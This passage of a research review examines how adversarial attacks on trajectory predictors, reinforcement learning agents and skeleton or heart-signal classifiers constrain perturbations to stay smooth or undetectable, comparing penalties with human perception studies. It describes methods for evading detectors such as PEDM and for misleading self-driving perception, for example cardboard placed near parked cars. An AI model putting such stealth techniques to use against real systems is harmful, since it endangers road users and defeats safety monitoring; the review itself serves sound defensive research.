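Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, argue that rigid physical limits trap the search, and they impose none. Like BASAR's attack on skeletons, theirs starts from a path that already fools the model and moves it towards the original while the model is still fooled. They expect a path close to the original to stay realistic. The attack made models misread the vehicle's intended manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases with changes below 0.45 metres. In a separate test, it multiplied prediction errors by 1.9 to 4.2.

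Moving a path towards its original reduces the roughness of the change in proportion, but doesn't favour a smooth change over a jagged one of the same size. In data with two positions per second, displacing a single point sideways by 0.45 metres requires 3.6 m/s² of sideways acceleration, nearly four times Zhang's limit for nuScenes. DTP-Attack has no equivalent of BASAR's repair step, so only closeness to the original path limits the roughness.

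*Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that places small pieces of cardboard near a parked car. The cardboard distorts the LiDAR readings of an approaching self-driving car, which then perceives the parked car in slightly wrong positions and predicts that it will pull out. To set limits on the attack, Yu and colleagues place objects at random 1,000 times, record the detector's errors, and keep the attack within three standard deviations of them. Vehicle physics would be the wrong limit here, because a detector's errors don't have to follow a path that a car could drive.

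In a test on 50 recorded scenes, the planned and predicted paths collided in 64% of cases, compared with 42% for an earlier attack that disturbed only one moment. Yu and colleagues write that the predicted paths are remarkably smooth and resemble normal driving, but those paths are the network's output. A passer-by would see a parked car with cardboard around it, and the smoothness of the predicted paths has no effect on whether that looks suspicious.

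### When a drivable path is enough

If the attacker has to drive the path, it must be physically possible. Paths used to test a prediction model should also be physically possible, because a failure on a path that no car could follow reveals little about the model's safety on the road. If the only observer is software that checks for impossible movements, a drivable path will pass.

A path can be physically possible and still look odd to other drivers. For example, a car could weave from one edge of its lane to the other and back every six seconds, moving 1 metre to each side of the centre. This needs a sideways acceleration of at most 1.1 m/s², changing by at most 1.1 m/s³. At any ordinary city speed, the path satisfies all of Zhang's limits for Apolloscape, including the 1-metre deviation, but someone driving behind the car would probably think its driver was drunk.

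Conversely, emergency braking for a child in the road may exceed the statistical limits, yet any witness would find it natural. People judge driving partly by the reasons for it, such as a junction, a pothole or a slow lorry, which a limit on acceleration does not reflect.

Researchers in neighbouring fields do ask people whether results look realistic. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), on generating dangerous situations to test driving systems, 30 experienced drivers watched videos and rated the realism of the surrounding vehicles' paths on a five-point scale from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic". Anyone who gave a rating below neutral had to explain why. Such explanations would be especially useful in evaluating an attack, because they could show whether raters objected to jerky movement or to movement without a purpose.

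For *CtRL-Sim* (2024), a traffic simulator, 24 participants compared 271 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in which a hostile vehicle behaved more realistically, or called it a tie. The results were less conclusive than those of a smaller pilot study. Like other preference tests, this one only ranks the methods. In a video study in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), 92 people, almost all with driving experience, judged vehicles cutting in. *PersonaDrive* (2026), a model that predicts paths for different driving styles, has a questionnaire on whether nine paths "appear physically natural, without excessive zigzagging". That comes close to the question the attacks leave open, but one answer for all nine paths doesn't show which of them looks wrong.

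An attack study could show drivers clips of altered and recorded paths one at a time, in mixed order and filmed from a following car, and ask whether anything about the driving seems strange. The viewpoint matters because the attack papers draw paths from above, where a sideways shift of half a metre is a slight bend in a line, but a driver behind sees the car drifting towards the lane marking.

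## Agents that act step by step: limits on change and on statistical detectability

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes its situation and acts, and training adjusts its choices to maximize its total reward over an episode (one run of the task). An attacker can alter the observation at each step, so that the agent acts on x′(t) = x(t) + δ(t) while the real situation is still x(t).

Heart traces and skeleton sequences are finished recordings when an attacker alters them, but an agent's episode is still running, so every mistaken action changes what really happens next. Unlike a viewer of a recording, the agent also has access to the action it took, so it can check whether that action could have produced the next observation.

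### A cap on how fast the perturbation changes

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, keep the usual size limit, ‖δ(t)‖ ≤ ε, and add a limit on the change from one step to the next:

‖δ(t+1) − δ(t)‖ ≤ η

They call a perturbation that obeys both limits temporally coupled. The step limit is a hard cap on the first difference of δ. In most experiments they set η to ε/5, so the perturbation needs at least five steps to grow from zero to its maximum size and ten to swing from one extreme to the other. An η above 2ε has no effect, because two perturbations within ε never differ by more than 2ε. The limit still allows δ to jitter, rising by η at one step and falling by η at the next.

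Liang and colleagues introduced the limit to rule out unrealistic attacks that could make an agent too cautious, not to hide the attack. For example, an attacker with only a size limit could make the wind blow hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next, which real wind doesn't do. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) makes a similar argument about an adversary who changes the parameters of the environment instead of the observations.

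Against one defended agent, WocaR-PPO, the attack did best at η = 0.02 and did worse as the limit loosened, even though a looser limit permits every attack that a tighter one does. The attackers are learning programs, so those with more freedom must have failed to find the best attack available to them. Liang and colleagues suggest that a smaller range of choices makes the search easier, and that steady pressure in one direction unbalances a simulated body more than alternating pressure.

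Liang and colleagues' defence, GRAD, trains the agent and the attacker in turn, each against a mixture of the other's earlier versions. On five simulated walking and running tasks, under temporally coupled attacks on observations, its average reward was 45% higher than that of the strongest rival defence. They did not test whether a detector or a person would notice the attacks.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, let the step limit grow, adding a fraction α of the previous perturbation's size at every step. This suits their aim of training agents against attacks that intensify, but because the limit never shrinks, it eventually stops constraining smoothness. With ε = 1, a starting limit of 0.2 and α = 0.1, a perturbation δ that stays at full size raises the step limit to 2 after 18 steps, after which δ may flip from one extreme to the other in a single step.

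### A cart that drifts the wrong way

Suppose a cart starts at rest and the agent pushes it to the right at every step. Each push lasts a fiftieth of a second and accelerates the cart at 10 m/s². The attacker shows the agent a cart that drifts left by 0.2 cm per step, under a size limit of 10 cm and a step limit of 2 cm. The last column gives the position the agent should expect from the positions it has seen and its latest push. All values are in centimetres.

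| Push | Real position | Shown position | Change in δ | Expected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

The perturbation stays within both limits for all five pushes. The shown path is also perfectly smooth, with second differences of zero, so a penalty on the acceleration of x′ would be lower for it than for the real path. But the shown position is 0.4 cm to the left of the expected one after every push. If the agent can normally predict the position to within a millimetre, it has good reason to suspect that something is wrong after one push and can be almost certain after five.

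The derivative matching that Wang and colleagues used for skeletons would also penalise this attack, because the second difference of δ is the same 0.4 cm. The two checks agree here because a push has the same effect wherever the cart is. They disagree when the physics depends on the situation. For example, an attacker could show a metre-long pole, hinged to a motionless cart and standing upright, at a constant tilt of 3 degrees. Once the offset is in place, δ doesn't change, so every penalty on its differences is zero. But a pole that leans 3 degrees falls, and half a second later it should lean more than 10 degrees. A constant offset can therefore contradict the physics at every step.

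### Comparing whole episodes

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit how far the agent's experience under attack may depart from its normal experience. Let τ be a whole episode as the agent experiences it, with all its observations and actions, and let P(τ) and Q(τ) be its probability without and with the attack. The attacker minimises the agent's reward subject to

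KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) · log( P(τ) / Q(τ) ) ≤ c

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. In that case no test can do better than guessing, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack perfect.

They illustrate this with a one-step task that starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. The agent must choose an action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the average reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, and the divergence is ⅓·ln(½) + ⅔·ln(2) ≈ 0.23. A perfectly undetectable attacker always reports A as B, and reports B as A half the time. The agent then sees A a third of the time, as it would without an attack, but the report is wrong two thirds of the time. The average reward falls to 1/6 rather than 0, so the undetectable attack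 does slightly less damage.

The order of P and Q in the formula matters. If an attack leaves 95% of episodes alone and shows something impossible in the rest, this divergence is only about 0.05, although anyone who saw one of those episodes would notice the attack at once. Swapping P and Q would make it infinite. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025), on attacks against control systems, also warns that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth for episodes of finite length.

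Estimating the divergence over whole episodes is hard, so in the larger tasks Franzmeyer and colleagues use a simpler penalty instead. They take the last observation shown to the agent and the action it chose, and compute the next observation the environment would produce. The penalty is the squared distance between that and the next observation actually shown, averaged over the last 50 steps. For the cart above, it would be 0.16 cm² at every step.

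They also build perfect attacks for tasks with symmetrical starting positions. The attacker mirrors the first observation, then shows the agent a simulation that starts from there and responds to the agent's real actions. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over. The perturbation can become very large as the simulation and the real environment diverge, so a size limit would rule out an attack that no test of the observations could detect.

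### What the automated detector caught

Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the agent a detector called PEDM, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action and scores the prediction error. A second rule adds up the scores and raises an alarm, tuned so that it wrongly flags about 3% of normal episodes. The ordinary attack in the table is also learned and has the same size limit as the illusory attack, but no constraint on detectability. Each cell gives the agent's reward, then the share of episodes flagged.

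| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Illusory attack | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The illusory attacks did serious damage in all four tasks, while the detector flagged them about as rarely as normal episodes, or less often. This is limited evidence that the learned illusory attack is hard to detect, because the attack minimised one-step prediction error, which is what PEDM measures, and Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the threshold c to the detector's sensitivity in each task. A detector that the attacker had not prepared for might have flagged it more often.

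### Ten students and 42 videos

In the same paper, ten university students who did not know the study's purpose watched short videos of two tasks: Pendulum, in which a motor holds a pendulum upright, and CartPole, the cart with a pole. They first saw an introductory video of each system without an attack. They then watched 18 Pendulum videos of 100 frames each and 24 CartPole videos of 10 frames each, in random order within each task, and marked whether each showed the same system as the introduction. The question did not mention attacks. Each kind of video appeared six times per task. The table shows how often the students marked a video as not the same, which Franzmeyer and colleagues count as suspicious. The minimum-norm attack, which looks for small changes, does not work on Pendulum.

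| Video | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary learned attack | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| Minimum-norm attack | – | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The students flagged the illusory videos about as often as the untouched ones. They were much less reliable than the software, PEDM. In these two tasks, PEDM flagged every episode under the other two attacks and about 3% of normal ones, while the students flagged about four fifths of the episodes under those attacks and a third of the normal ones.

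Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the students could not distinguish the illusory attack from no attack, but they base this on a non-significant difference, without an equivalence test. The percentages fit nine participants better than ten, since 31.5% is 17 of 54 answers and no whole number out of 60 gives it. With nine participants, and treating all answers as independent, the students could plausibly have flagged illusory videos anywhere from 14 percentage points less often to 11 points more often than untouched ones. The reported standard deviations don't help in estimating this uncertainty, because each is a third of its percentage, a pattern that real answers would be unlikely to produce.

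The CartPole videos were very short, probably because the pole stayed up for only about ten steps under attack. For the videos, Franzmeyer and colleagues also added a penalty on the largest single error, so the students saw a somewhat different attack from the standard one. The study does not mention showing them which way the agent pushed. Without that information, a viewer can judge whether the motion looks plausible but not whether it matches the agent's actions, so the cart that drifts smoothly left would probably look fine. PEDM had the actions as well as the motion.

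### Detectors that look at more than one step

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* how smooth noise can evade the detector PEDM. They trained agents on observations with random noise. Partway through a test episode, they made each noise value depend on earlier ones without changing the noise's overall size. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring values, the noise drifts instead of jittering, and its average squared step is 20 times smaller, so a smoothness penalty would favour it over the original noise.

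Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal step higher than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. On CartPole observations, the detector PEDM scored between 0.51 and 0.62. A new detector, DEXTER, which computes statistics over a window of ten steps, scored between 0.81 and 0.93. Nasvytis and colleagues cite illusory attacks as a reason to want such a detector, but they tested with noise rather than an attacker who could adapt to the detector.

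Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six tasks with injected faults. In their own detector, using the action raised AUROC by only 0.010, whereas averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using one raised it by 0.040 at medium severity. The link between action and result may still matter, because a trained agent usually does the same thing in the same situation, so a model that sees only the states can probably infer most of the actions. Mittag and colleagues also found that eight of the detectors appeared to detect faults in clean episodes, because scores drift as an episode goes on. Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps before and after the change within an episode, so drift may have affected their scores too.

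An attack that doesn't limit how much its alterations change between steps can be detected from those changes alone. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an attack that raised electricity consumption by nearly 10% by altering the observations of an agent in a power system. The altered observations passed a statistical test that compared them with normal ones without regard to order, but the attack was clearly detectable when the researchers ran the test on the changes between successive observations. Limiting those changes could have made the attack harder to detect.

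### Agents that see images

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks don't scale to images and that limits on the size of a perturbation prevent an attacker from changing what a picture shows. Their attack, SHIFT, generates new frames with a diffusion model. They distinguish two kinds of stealth. A frame is history-aligned if it could follow from what the agent has already seen, and a sequence is trajectory-faithful if it stays close to the true sequence. The first roughly means plausible and the second imperceptible.

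One example is a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. One version of SHIFT deletes only the pedestrian, which stays close to the truth but makes a person vanish between frames. The other shows an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. This drive is self-consistent, but a single true observation would expose it as false. Sun and colleagues, who give this example, argue that no existing attack changes the meaning of the scene, fits the history and stays close to the truth at the same time.

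In a test of a temporally coupled attack on the video game Freeway, a defended agent scored 28.5 with the step limit and 29.0 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two versions of SHIFT reduced the score to 21.8 and 10.6.

Sun and colleagues, however, measure history alignment with the Wasserstein distance between successive frames, which is based on how far pixels must move to turn one frame into the next. This measures smoothness and ignores the agent's actions. A car that glides forward while the agent brakes would score well, although the frames contradict the definition of history alignment. *CIVA* (2026), which uses the illusory attack as a baseline for image-based agents, simplifies the constraint differently. Its version of the attack penalises the visual distance between each altered frame and a prediction of the clean frame, which keeps the picture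 close to the truth but doesn't compare whole episodes.

Sun and colleagues call SHIFT more perceptually stealthy than earlier attacks, but they base this on computed scores and report no study with people. Viewers might well not notice that a pedestrian is missing if the video never shows one, but they would be more likely to notice one who disappears halfway across the road.

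## What people notice in movement and curves, compared with what the penalties measure

Most of the attacks described so far depend on an assumption about what people notice, and few of their designers checked it. Vision and computer animation researchers have tested parts of it by altering movements in controlled ways and asking people what they saw. Their results support smoothness as a first guess at what looks natural, but also show several cases where that guess is wrong.

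### Why smoothness is a reasonable first guess

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can clearly see walking, running or dancing in ten or twelve bright spots on the joints of someone moving in the dark. When the spots stand still, viewers can no longer tell what the person is doing, which is another reason to distrust judgements made from printed frames. People's ability to recognise movement from so little also helps explain why altered skeletons do well in labelling tests.

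Recognising a walk is easier than finding it natural, and the best-known argument for smoothness comes from a different field, the control of movement. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, modelled how people move their arms in a plane. They proposed that of all the paths a hand could take, it takes the one with the least jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration. The quantity to minimise is

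C = ∫ (jerk)² dt

over the whole movement. For a straight reach of length D that lasts a time T and starts and ends at rest, the minimum is

x(t) = D · (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t/T

A 30 cm reach divided into five equal time intervals then has steps of 1.7, 7.8, 11.0, 7.8 and 1.7 cm. The hand speeds up gently and slows down just as gently. The model matched real arm movements in both general shape and measured detail. A trembling hand, or one that starts at full speed, has a much higher C, so a penalty on roughness removes many movements that arms don't normally make.

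However, the model compares only reaches with the same D and T. Putting the best path into the formula gives C = 720 · D²/T⁵, so a reach that is 10% shorter has a 19% lower C, and one that takes 10% longer has a 38% lower C. People would not call the shorter or slower reach more natural for that reason. A penalty on the roughness of x′ does compare motions with different D and T, because the attacker can change how far and how fast the body moves.

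The naturalness score that Chang and colleagues proposed in 2026 has the same weakness, because lower values always count as better and a motionless body gets the lowest. They also plotted the amounts of fast and slow variation in the altered movements and compared them with real recordings. This comparison is a sounder use of smoothness, because a movement that is too smooth departs from the real curve just as a rough one does.

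People also make corrections as they reach for something. When the target is small, their hands often speed up and slow down several times near the end of the movement. An attack that removed these corrections would make the movement smoother but less like a person aiming at something.

### Jumps and gravity

Editing a recorded movement nearly always introduces errors, so animators want to know which ones viewers notice. In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors of different kinds and sizes to recorded human jumps and measured how well people detected them. People noticed errors in horizontal speed more readily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more readily than added deceleration.

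The skeleton penalties don't account for either difference. They square the change in acceleration and add up the three axes, so a given change gets the same penalty whether it points forwards or upwards and whether it speeds the body up or slows it down. To match human perception more closely, an attacker would need to weight these cases differently. Reitsma and Pollard proposed a measure of this kind for bodies in flight.

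In *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others’ jumping motion*, Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024) directly tested the role of gravity in how natural a jump looks. They displayed five recorded jumps as 41 moving points each, and multiplied the height by a factor H and the duration by a factor T. Each factor had nine values between about a half and two, giving 81 combinations. Thirty-two people saw one jumper in all 81 versions and rated how natural the speed looked on a scale from 0 to 1.

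Under normal gravity, a jump twice as high takes about 1.4 times as long, and more generally T has to equal √H. Any other combination implies a different gravity, equal to the real one multiplied by H/T². The ratings were highest near T = √H, including for heights and durations well away from the recorded ones. Yokosaka and colleagues measured the mismatch as

d = | ln T − ½ ln H |

which is half the logarithm of the ratio between the implied gravity and the real one, ignoring the sign. The correlation between d and the average rating was −0.90.

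This result shows that altered motion can look plausible even when the change is easy to notice. People found jumps natural at twice the height and 1.4 times the duration of the recording, which is a large and obvious difference. SMART's acceleration matching would penalise such a jump heavily, because the altered body is still in the air when the original has landed.

In the earlier example, where plain smoothing flattened a 30 cm jump to 22 cm, d is 0.16, while the most extreme versions in the experiment had a d of 1.05. If ratings fell evenly as d increased, from about 0.65 for the best versions to 0.2 for the worst, the flattened jump would lose roughly 0.07. A viewer who saw it alone might well accept it, so flattened jumps are a problem mainly for attackers who need the change to be imperceptible.

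Yokosaka and colleagues then assumed that viewers use the speed at take-off to predict how a body would move under normal gravity, and react to the difference between that prediction and the movement they see. Errors in speed had a correlation of −0.89 with the ratings, errors in acceleration −0.79 and errors in height −0.58. Height error, which had the weakest correlation, is the most similar of the three to a limit on position.

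The experiment can't show that viewers track speed throughout the jump, because an error in total duration predicts the ratings equally well. It also can't show how viewers respond to trembling, because all 81 versions were smooth. The participants saw neither the crouch before the jump nor the landing, where a real jump is roughest.

People seem to be much less sensitive to errors in rotation. A body in the air keeps a constant angular momentum, roughly its amount of spin. Majkowska and Faloutsos (2007), in *Flipping with Physics*, turned recorded single somersaults into double ones, a process that introduces errors in angular momentum of up to about 20%. Viewers did not judge motions with small errors of this kind to be less correct than the originals, and sometimes judged them more correct. This held for abrupt errors as well as smooth ones. An acceleration penalty would charge more for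 the abrupt ones, although viewers apparently did not mind them. (Few people have seen enough somersaults to know how they should look, so the tolerance may not extend to walking.)

### How the figure looks on the screen

How a character is drawn also affects how well people notice differences in its movement. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin showed people pairs of movements, both on a stick figure or both on a body with solid surfaces, and asked whether the two movements were the same. People were better at noticing differences on the solid body for all three kinds of change tested. Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, similarly found that people were more sensitive to some errors in jumps when the character looked more human. They suspect that seeing the preparation for the jump may be important.

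Wang and colleagues asked viewers to judge bare skeletons. Viewers might have answered "changed" more than 18% of the time if the altered movements had been shown on a realistic body. This difference would matter if an attacker had to perform the altered movement in front of a camera, where people would see the body, but not if a guard monitored only skeletons.

### Limbs that change length

Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne, in *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, measured how far an animator can stretch a limb before viewers notice. Observers watched a two-segment arm, drawn as if seen from above, with the shoulder fixed and the hand moving in a circle. The table gives the smallest change in length that observers reliably detected.

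| What the observer was doing | Change in length | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for a change at a posture that stayed the same within each block of trials | Brief lengthening | 2.7% |
| Watching for a change that varied from trial to trial | Brief lengthening | 5.6% |
| Counting the hand's changes of direction | Lengthening over 4 seconds | 6.9% |
| Counting the hand's changes of direction | Shortening over 4 seconds | 19.7% |

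For a 25 cm forearm, these thresholds range from 7 mm to almost 5 cm. In a larger group of 46 people, the last two figures were 8.0% and 18.4%, so the difference between lengthening and shortening is well supported. When observers had to watch a separate moving dot, they found slower changes harder to see than faster ones, over durations from 0.05 to 4 seconds.

These thresholds help interpret two of the skeleton attacks. ISAAC-K lets bones lengthen or shorten by up to 10%. A slow lengthening of 10% is above the threshold even for people busy with another task, but a shortening of 10% is well below it, so the limit is too loose for lengthening and possibly stricter than necessary for shortening. In the BASAR tests, viewers strongly preferred the repaired movements overall, although the unrepaired ones changed bone lengths by an average of only 0.66% on one model and 1.81% on another, both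 below 2.7%. Unless a few bones were stretched far more than these averages, viewers of the attacks on those two models were probably reacting to how the limbs moved rather than to their length.

Observers who knew what kind of change to expect could detect one of 2.7%, while those who did not needed 5.6%, and a side task raised the threshold further. Viewers in side-by-side tests are told to look for a change, so they probably notice more than a person glancing at a monitor would. Drawing stick figures creates a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured which bias is larger for these attacks.

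### Curves on a chart

A plotted curve has no body or gravity, so viewers can only compare shapes. Computer scientists have many formulas for the similarity of two curves. In *Evaluating Subjective Accuracy in Time Series Pattern-Matching Using Human-Annotated Rankings*, Eichmann and Zgraggen point out that researchers usually judge these formulas by how well they sort labelled data. Much of that work disregards whether people would call the curves similar, so Eichmann and Zgraggen used rankings made by people instead.

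Chen and colleagues rely on this study and on a later one, which examined how drawing a series as a line or as bands of colour affects which series look alike. According to them, formulas comparing overall patterns, such as dynamic time warping, match human rankings better than formulas comparing values point by point.

This evidence does not apply to the variance of first differences, which they used in place of time warping, because the two formulas can give completely different results. Suppose a trace reads 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and the altered version reads 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, with the spike one sample late. Time warping can stretch one curve to fit the other exactly, so the distance is zero. The perturbation is 0, 0, −10, 10, 0, 0. Its first differences are 0, −10, 20, −10 and 0, and their variance is 120, a very high score for a change that delays a heartbeat by 1/300 of a second.

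The reverse happens when the attacker raises a whole trace by a constant amount. The variance is then zero, but the time-warping distance is not, because stretching a curve along the time axis can't move it back down. The support for Chen's measure therefore comes from the crowd workers' comparisons, which showed only that people preferred its results to those of a penalty on size.

### The same argument about images

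Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had already made a similar argument about images in 2018. A norm combines all the changes between two images into a single distance, and they argued that closeness in the standard norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

The straight-line distance between two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, does not reliably show whether they look alike to people. In a plain grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 5 levels out of 255 gives a distance of 500. Darkening a single 10 by 10 square by 50 levels also gives 500, but anyone would see the square. If the picture instead consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, with alternating grey levels of 100 and 150, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 50. The distance is then 5,000, but the viewer sees the same stripes.

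*Smooth Adversarial Examples* also noted in 2019 that user studies had found these norms largely unsuitable and that more sophisticated measures had limits too. To check their own attack, the team built a tool that magnifies departures from local smoothness in a single image, without the original. The tool exposed the patterns left by several popular attacks but not those left by theirs. The test is demanding in one respect, because it can reveal traces that the naked eye would miss, but it covers only the kind of trace that the attack was designed to avoid.

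Researchers have since put more weight on whether an altered input looks real and less on its distance from the original. The 2025 framework SCOOTER asks people whether altered images look real. In 2026, Chang and colleagues made a similar shift for skeletons, arguing that a movement close to a natural one may itself be unnatural. A larger change can also be the better one, since Wang and colleagues' viewers preferred larger changes that kept the dynamics to smaller ones that broke them. No computed measure has settled how to judge whether movement looks natural. For animated 3D figures, *Quality assessment of 3D human animation* (2025) still describes quality assessment as challenging and notes that each measure typically covers one specific aspect.

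### Smooth but unnatural, rough but natural

Smoothness is likewise neither necessary nor sufficient for a sequence to look natural. The table shows a body that rises off the floor, a fist that hits a pad, and a fist that slows down before reaching the pad. Positions are in centimetres, one per frame, at 30 frames a second.

| Movement | First differences | Second differences | Sum of squared second differences |
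|---|---|---|---|
| Body rising: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Fist hitting a pad: 0, 10, 20, 30, 30, 30 | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −10, 0 | 100 |
| Fist slowing first: 0, 10, 20, 26, 29, 30 | 10, 10, 6, 3, 1 | 0, −4, −3, −2 | 29 |

The rising body gets a perfect score, as does someone standing still. A real jump has a second difference of about −1.09 cm in every frame of flight, so a penalty on acceleration scores levitation better than jumping. By the jump experiment's measure, the rising body's implied gravity is zero and its mismatch d is infinite. Penalising differences from the original's acceleration doesn't help if the original was standing still, because a steady rise adds no acceleration. Only a position term or a limit ε stops the body from floating away, and with an ε of 5 cm it could still hover visibly above the floor.

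The arm that grows by a millimetre a frame is a similar case. After four seconds a 25 cm forearm has gained 12 cm, or 48%, about seven times the threshold for noticing a lengthening over that time. The second differences are zero, and even a penalty on squared first differences adds up to only 1.2 cm² for the growth, compared with 2 cm² for a 1 cm twitch lasting one frame. Limits on bone length catch this error, which smoothness penalties miss.

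The fist that hits the pad moves at 3 metres a second and stops within a frame, a deceleration of 90 m/s², or about nine times gravity. This sudden stop makes it look like a punch. Slowing the fist before it reaches the pad cuts the acceleration penalty by 71%, so penalizing the acceleration of x′ gives an attacker an incentive to turn punches into pulled punches. Koren and colleagues' path length is 30 cm for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Penalizing the difference from the original's acceleration instead removes the incentive. The slowed punch's accelerations differ from the real one's by 0, −4, 7 and −2. The squares of these differences sum to a penalty of 69, while the real punch's penalty is zero.

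Smoothing can add a small contact error to a step that had none. If a heel comes down through heights of 6, 3, 0, 0 and 0 cm, averaging each height with its two neighbours leaves the heel 1 cm above the floor when it should land.

In a heart recording, the tall spike of each beat is the roughest part of the trace and also the part that readers most expect. The 2019 and 2020 attacks on heart recordings both smoothed the perturbation δ, so the spikes already in the recording add nothing to the penalty. But if the attacker adds an extra beat, δ is itself a spike and gets a heavy penalty. The result could still pass as a real recording, because many healthy people have extra beats from time to time. Smoothing δ therefore discourages new roughness even when it would look natural.

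### What each study penalised and asked

The last column of the table below uses the three senses of "natural" defined at the start, and "nobody" means the study reported no formal test with observers.

| Case | Penalised or limited | Observers and question | Sense of natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues, two-person movement | Distance between neighbouring frames of x′ | 82 people: where does the predicted reaction become recognisable? | None, since they judged the model's output |
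| Han and colleagues, heart recordings | Roughness of δ, through averaging | 2 clinicians: same class? Which is the original? | Meaning-preserving; imperceptible |
| Chen and colleagues, heart recordings | Variance of the first differences of δ | 57 crowd workers: which is closer to the original? 3 cardiologists: which rhythm? | Imperceptible, as a ranking only; meaning-preserving |
| Pialla and colleagues, time series | Size and absolute first differences of δ | Nobody | None |
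| Pony and colleagues, flickering video | Size, first and second differences of δ | Nobody | None |
| StyleFool, repainted video | Change between frames of x′, after allowing for motion | 160 crowd workers: how natural? Which clips are real? | Plausible |
| CIASA, skeletons | Acceleration of x′ | Viewers in the SMART team's comparison: has it changed? | Imperceptible |
| Wang and colleagues, SMART, skeletons | Gap from the original in position, acceleration and bone length | 41 people: which label? Which is more natural? Has it changed? | Meaning-preserving; plausible, as a ranking only; imperceptible |
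| BASAR, skeletons | Gap in acceleration, plus anatomical rules | 50 people: the same three questions | The same three |
| ISAAC-K, skeletons | Reversals of δ between frames, and bone length | 80 crowd workers: which label? How natural? Which is real? | Meaning-preserving; plausible |
| Chang and colleagues, skeletons | Departure from a learned range of real movement | Volunteers: which of these were attacked? | Plausible |
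| Zhang and colleagues, AdvDO and SA-Attack, vehicle paths | Speed, acceleration or steering | Nobody | None |
| Liang and colleagues, agents | Change in δ from step to step | Nobody | None |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, agents | Gap between the expected and the shown observation | 10 students: is this the same system? | Plausible |
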